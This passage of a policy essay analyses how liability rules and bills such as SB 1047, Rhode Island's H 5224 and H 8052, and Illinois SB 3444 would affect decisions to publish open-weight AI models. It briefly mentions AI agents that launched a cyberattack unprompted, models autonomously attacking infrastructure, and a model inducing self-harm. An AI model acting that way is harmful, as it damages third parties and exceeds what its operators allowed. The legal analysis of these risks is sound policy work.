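However, Ramakrishnan also values negligence because victims have to investigate how a company behaved, and their findings can damage its reputation or lead to regulation. He cites evidence that private lawyers have directly helped start car recalls. If a judge dismisses a claim at the outset, the victim may never see the developer's safety tests or internal messages. That matters little if the claim concerns e-mail, but those documents could be the only proof that C's developer knew about the risk of catastrophe.

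Mistaken dismissals would also weaken deterrence. Even with $10 billion of compulsory insurance, C's developer would publish if judges wrongly dismissed more than a third of valid claims, even if juries decided the rest correctly. Strict liability for a listed capability would remove the question of reasonable care, leaving judges fewer grounds to dismiss valid claims, though victims would still have to prove causation.

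Recent incidents may make good negligence claims harder to dismiss. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Ryan Calo says OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if Hugging Face sued, but later defendants will not be able to. He thinks proving that a similar incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". This would help victims of an open model that attacked someone unprompted. It would help victims of deliberate misuse less, because OpenAI's agents acted without a criminal's instructions.

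Early dismissal would still require judges to draw lines between capabilities, because they would have to decide which claims to dismiss. If a judge ruled that developers owe no duty when criminals misuse an efficient e-mail tool, the ruling would need a limit, or C's developer would rely on it too. The judge would draw that line at the harmless end of the series, while supporters of strict liability draw theirs at the dangerous end.

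The two approaches could therefore work together. Judges could dismiss claims that concern only ordinary abilities like A's, while a legislature imposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the capabilities of designing pathogens and autonomously attacking infrastructure. Negligence would still govern models like B, so a court could consider their benefits. If judges dismissed half of the unjustified claims against B's developer before trial, the developer would release B as long as it thought the chance that a jury would wrongly find it liable on a remaining claim was below two in three.

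## Thresholds, exemptions and safe harbours in actual laws and bills

Most AI liability bills rely on facts such as how much a model cost to train, how much damage it did or whether its developer published it to make money. These facts are easier to check than dangerous capabilities, which these bills do not list, but none of them reliably separates B from C.

### SB 1047's size thresholds

California's SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations costing more than $100 million. The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or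 nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included equally serious harm from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The state's attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill left victims' existing rights intact but did not give them a new right to sue.

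SB 1047 would not have applied to A, which cost $1 million to train. It would have covered B, which cost $150 million, but not C, which cost $80 million and could do over 100 times as much damage as B. The bill's definition of critical harm distinguishes the three releases better, because B and C could both do far more damage than its $500 million threshold, and A could not reach it. But a developer would have had to consider that definition only if its model already met the size thresholds.

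C could cost less than B even if its training used more computing. Suppose $100 million bought exactly 10²⁶ operations when B's developer began training, and the price of computing halved over the next year. B would have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million, and C, trained a year later, would have used 1.6 × 10²⁶ at a cost of $80 million. A state agency was to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million threshold could rise only with inflation, so the agency could never have extended the bill to C. Zvi Mowshowitz reassured developers of cheaper models that this exemption "cannot later be changed without passing another law," and it would have protected C's developer too.

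B's developer might still have published it. Courts would probably have allowed the release if they had weighed B's benefits when deciding whether its risk was unreasonable, but they might have forbidden it over a 2% chance of $3 billion in damage if they had looked only at the danger. The bill also required annual audits and a written safety plan, but these applied to hosted models too, so they gave the developer little reason to prefer hosting.

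An injunction, a court order that could forbid a release, was the remedy best suited to a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe, because unlike damages it works just as well against a company with few assets. But the attorney general would have needed to act before the developer uploaded the weights. Developers had up to 30 days after releasing a model to send the attorney general their assessment of its possible harms, and by then thousands of people might have downloaded the weights.

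### Modified models and other sources of information

Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations fine-tuning a covered model would have become the developer of a new one. A company that spent $20 million adapting B for drug design could therefore have taken on its own duties. B's developer would have had to anticipate cheaper changes, because its safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker with a million dollars' worth of computing, who would have been well below the threshold.

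The final text seems to contain a mistake. It counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excluded almost every cheap modification. This might not have mattered, because a court could still have found that the original model materially enabled the harm.

The bill included a partial test of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from a source other than a covered model. Two American companies with equally dangerous models therefore could not have used each other's releases as an excuse. But the same rule applied to foreign models. A model as cheap as C would have counted as another source, while a large Chinese model would not have, even if no American court could reach its developer.

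### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. C is an example of what he feared. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

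Newsom's first criticism is right about C, but it is a reason to add other tests, not to abandon regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His second criticism is less helpful for open weights, because the same model could be used in a hospital or by someone attacking a power station. A rule based on the setting could govern the hospital but would do little about an attacker who ignored it.

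Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, accepted that the key question was whether to regulate by model size or by actual risk. He described the choice as either requiring developers to build the most capable models safely or letting them build those models unsafely and imposing restrictions afterwards. His argument applies more strongly to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because developers cannot recall the copies once they have published the weights.

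A threshold based on size is also more practical than one based on danger, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will buy before training starts but may not discover a dangerous ability until the model is finished. This makes size a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but a much worse way to decide which developers should pay for harm, since by then a court has evidence of what the model did.

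### The cliff at the threshold

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that exemptions for cheap models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has no clear way to comply. It says open models have already exceeded such thresholds in the European Union.

SB 1047's text partly supports the essay's complaint that courts would judge open developers by the customs of closed ones. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to compare its safety plan with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. If most of those companies hosted their models and monitored users, an open developer's plan could have looked inferior. But the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so they would not have had to recall published weights.

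Mowshowitz answered that the law would not apply below $100 million, and that above it developers would owe only reasonable care, the default in common law. They would not have to prove that a model was safe or prevent every harm. If so, crossing the threshold would mainly add audits, paperwork and the attorney general's new powers, rather than take a developer from no liability to unlimited liability. The developers of A and C could already be sued for negligence.

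His answer fails if the law changes from negligence to strict liability at the same point. Suppose a model has B's benefits and risks but costs $99 million to train, just under the threshold, and a court would find its release reasonable. Its developer publishes it and gains $20 million. If the model had cost $101 million, the developer would expect to pay $60 million and would host it instead. Companies would have a strong incentive to stop training just below the threshold, even if a slightly larger model would be more useful.

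Lawmakers could phase in liability gradually instead of imposing it all at one threshold. For example, strict liability could cover none of the harm from a model costing $100 million, all of it at $200 million, and a rising share in between. This would remove most of the incentive to stop spending at $99 million, but it would not make cost a better measure of danger. B's developer would pay for half of the harm, or $30 million on average, and would still host the model. C's developer would pay nothing under the rule.

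### Rhode Island's strict-liability bills

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) combined SB 1047's size thresholds with strict liability. It would have made developers of covered models liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", for certain injuries to people who were not users of the model. The bill otherwise followed the principle that Weil supports. Developers would have been liable only if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model could have intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct.

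Senator Victoria Gu, one of the sponsors, said in a statement published by What's Up Newp (2025) that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". It therefore did not cover deliberate misuse, such as using C to attack a power grid, however much the model had cost to train.

Rhode Island's bill could have made a developer strictly liable when a modified copy of its model behaved in a way nobody expected, but not when a user deliberately misused the model. AI Frontiers lists the state among those that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for "misuse or modification by third parties", but only the modification part fits this bill. Many of the worst fears about open weights concern deliberate misuse, so the bill gave developers less reason to keep weights private than its strictness suggests.

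The bill could still have stopped the release of B. Its developer would gain $20 million from publishing, so it would have hosted the model instead if accidents covered by the bill made up more than a third of the $60 million in expected harm. The bill would not have applied to A or C, because both cost less than $100 million.

The condition about what users could anticipate would have weakened the bill over time. The first user whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers can say that nobody expected it. After several well-publicised break-ins, a court might decide that users should have anticipated the next one. Strict liability would then no longer apply, although the victim could still claim negligence. The bill also gave developers a defence if the model had met the standard of care expected of humans doing the same job.

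The Senate version died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). Representative Lauren Carson, who had introduced the House version, then introduced another bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). On 26 March, a committee recommended holding it for further study, and BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action as of early April.

The new bill drops both size thresholds and protects users as well as bystanders. It would cover accidental harm from A, B and C, but still exclude conduct that users intended. A's developer would publish because it would expect to pay at most $2 million. C's developer would also publish, even if the whole 0.5% risk came from accidents, because it has only $5 billion to lose. B's developer is again the least likely to publish.

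Dropping the thresholds also exposes people who build on open models. The bill defines a developer as anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model, so a student who fine-tuned model A on a home computer could be strictly liable if it later misbehaved. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, is narrower and would treat a business that deploys an AI product as its developer only if the business made a "material and substantial change" to the product or intentionally misused it contrary to its warranty.

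Unlike the 2025 bill, H 8052 would also give developers an "absolute defense" if their model had met the human standard of care, even against claims under the common law or existing statutes. The bill could therefore remove some liability that developers already have, although supporters might welcome it for making developers pay more.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, SB 3444, would have excused developers from liability for the largest harms, which it calls "critical harms", unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it until the release, and publish a summary of its test results when it released the model. Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms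 from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that critics called it unusually permissive.

The shield covers a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, whereas SB 1047 required both. If C used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example, it would qualify despite its low cost. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

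The table shows what the developer would owe under the four bills if each release did its possible harm without human direction, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It assumes that A used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, that no victims were users, and that the developer had no defence under the Rhode Island bills.

| Bill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Whatever existing law requires | Damages if the developer was careless | Whatever existing law requires |
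| H 5224 | Whatever existing law requires | $3 billion | Whatever existing law requires |
| H 8052 | $100 million | $3 billion | $400 billion, of which it could pay $5 billion |
| SB 3444, if the developer met the conditions | Whatever existing law requires | Nothing, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally | Nothing, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |

Under SB 3444, A's developer could be sued over $100 million of damage, while C's developer would be excused for $400 billion. Liability would also drop abruptly as damage increased. B's developer could be liable for all of the damage if its worst accident did $900 million of it, but would owe nothing if the accident did $1.1 billion. The deterrence reply requires the expected payment to be highest for models like C, and this bill would reduce it to almost zero.

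The shield would not cover every catastrophe. If hackers directed C step by step in an attack on the grid, the harm would involve meaningful human intervention, and C's developer could still be liable. If they just told C to attack and left it to work out how, lawyers could argue over whether that instruction was meaningful intervention. The release of a biological weapon would count as critical harm even if people had planned every detail.

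SB 3444 requires relatively little in return. The safety plan must describe the developer's tests, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and actions it "may take" if a model reaches them. The bill does not set the thresholds, so a developer could write a plan that allowed it to publish C. It could also qualify without a new plan if it expected C not to differ materially from a model it had already evaluated. The bill requires a plan for monitoring only where the developer deploys the model itself, so a company that published its model's weights would have less to do than one that hosted its model.

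The exception for recklessness is the main safeguard against abuse of the shield. A court might well find a developer reckless for publishing C after its own tests showed a one in 200 chance of catastrophe. However, a developer that never discovered the risk would find it easier to keep the shield, which gives developers another reason not to test.

Dean Ball made a better argument for exchanging liability for safety rules in early 2025 in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. He wrote that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. He suggested that developers might accept a regulator in return for limits on their liability, or receive a safe harbour for following best practices set by industry or a standards body. A developer that thought it had a better method could ignore those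 practices and rely on its insurance.

C supports part of his argument. Its developer has $5 billion in assets and, without required insurance, publishes whether or not it is liable. Excusing the developer from liability would therefore lose little deterrence, and the public would gain a great deal if an outside body could stop the release. But SB 3444 does not require outside approval, and it would also undermine compulsory insurance, which was enough to deter C's developer in the earlier examples. An insurer would charge very little to cover damages that the law had already excused, so the developer could buy the policy and publish.

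The bill stalled in the Senate. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026. The Senate set a committee deadline of 27 March, extended it three times, and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), lists no committee vote, and in mid-July BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the May referral as the last action.

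### Revenue thresholds

On 27 May, five days after SB 3444 stalled, the Illinois House unanimously passed a different bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors from 2028. According to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), it applies to companies with at least $500 million in revenue whose models exceed a very high computing threshold. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million, but under an amendment, the bill does not create a private right to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

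If B and C passed these thresholds, the penalties alone would not keep either model private, since the developer earns $20 million by publishing B and $50 million by publishing C. An audit might still uncover a danger. If it did, the developer might be embarrassed into hosting the model instead of publishing it, or victims could cite the finding in a negligence case.

California also lightened the rules for smaller companies in SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill required a less demanding transparency report from frontier developers making less than $500 million, and full safety frameworks only from large developers.

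Revenue is a sensible measure of how much paperwork a company can afford, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with little revenue could borrow $80 million and train C. Liability already deters companies with so few assets the least, and a revenue threshold would also subject this one to lighter safety rules.

### Commercial and non-commercial release

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring victims to prove fault. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules, has a similar exclusion, according to Slater, and places lighter duties on some organisations that look after open-source software.

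The developer in the examples would probably not qualify for the exemption, because it expects to make money by publishing all three models. It could be liable if a court found one of them defective. A charity that published the same weights with no commercial purpose could be exempt. The exemption could therefore cover a charity that released C but not a company that released the harmless A to sell consulting services.

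The exemption does have an economic justification. A university that earned nothing from publishing A would keep none of the $200 million benefit, so strict liability for even $2 million of expected harm could discourage it from publishing. Companies that earn money from their releases can bear such costs more easily. A lack of commercial activity roughly indicates that a developer captures little of the benefit, but not how much harm the model might do.

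For C, the exemption would remove liability in a case where liability could deter release. The company publishes C because its $50 million gain exceeds the $25 million it expects to pay. Without the exemption, a charity with the same assets but no financial gain would also expect to pay $25 million, so it would have a good reason to host the model instead, unless it cared enough about openness to accept the cost.

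American products liability makes a similar distinction. The third Restatement covers people who give products away to promote some other commercial activity, which is why Ramakrishnan thinks a developer's motive for publishing its weights matters. Whether AI models count as products is also unsettled, although a federal trial court in Florida decided in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot did.

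He imagines a teenager who downloads an open model that its developer failed to test properly. The model then induces the teenager to self-harm. Whether products liability applies could depend on why the developer published the model, even if the injury and the carelessness were the same. Unlike the shield in SB 3444, the commercial test still lets the victim sue for negligence, which applies whatever the developer's motive unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

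Courts could extend products liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would make the wrong people liable. Products liability can reach everyone who distributes a defective product, not only its maker. If it no longer required a commercial motive, a hobbyist who downloaded a model and built it into a free online application could be liable for the model's defects along with the original developer. Judges could exempt hobbyists, but he thinks a long series of exceptions would make the law less orderly and predictable. A developer's lawyers would then find it harder to advise on a release, which is one of the problems that clear thresholds are meant to solve.

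### Open licences in California's age-checking law

Open-source groups won a different kind of exemption in California in 2026. The state's 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. Slater explains that this suits Apple or Microsoft, but that volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also appeared to make people who contributed code to an operating system responsible for compliance.

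After these groups objected, legislators revised the rules in a follow-up bill. The revised text covers complete operating systems and consumer applications but not the software components inside them. It also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

A licence is much easier to check than a motive. A developer's lawyer can read it before the release, and nobody has to search company e-mails to find out whether the developer hoped to sell cloud services. But a similar exemption from liability could cover all three releases if their developer chose a sufficiently permissive licence. An exemption for components could also cover them, since a model is usually one part of a larger product.

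The exemption makes sense for age checks because companies such as Apple can still ask for a child's birth date even if a small volunteer Linux project does not. Nobody could step in that way if a terrorist ran model C at home.

Slater argues that developers of open models should still face some regulation, but that their duties should reflect what they know and control, and that the law should not broadly require them to monitor later uses. C's developer could fairly use this principle to resist a duty to watch everyone who downloads the model. The principle would be a weaker defence if the developer's own tests had revealed the danger, because the developer controlled whether to upload the weights.
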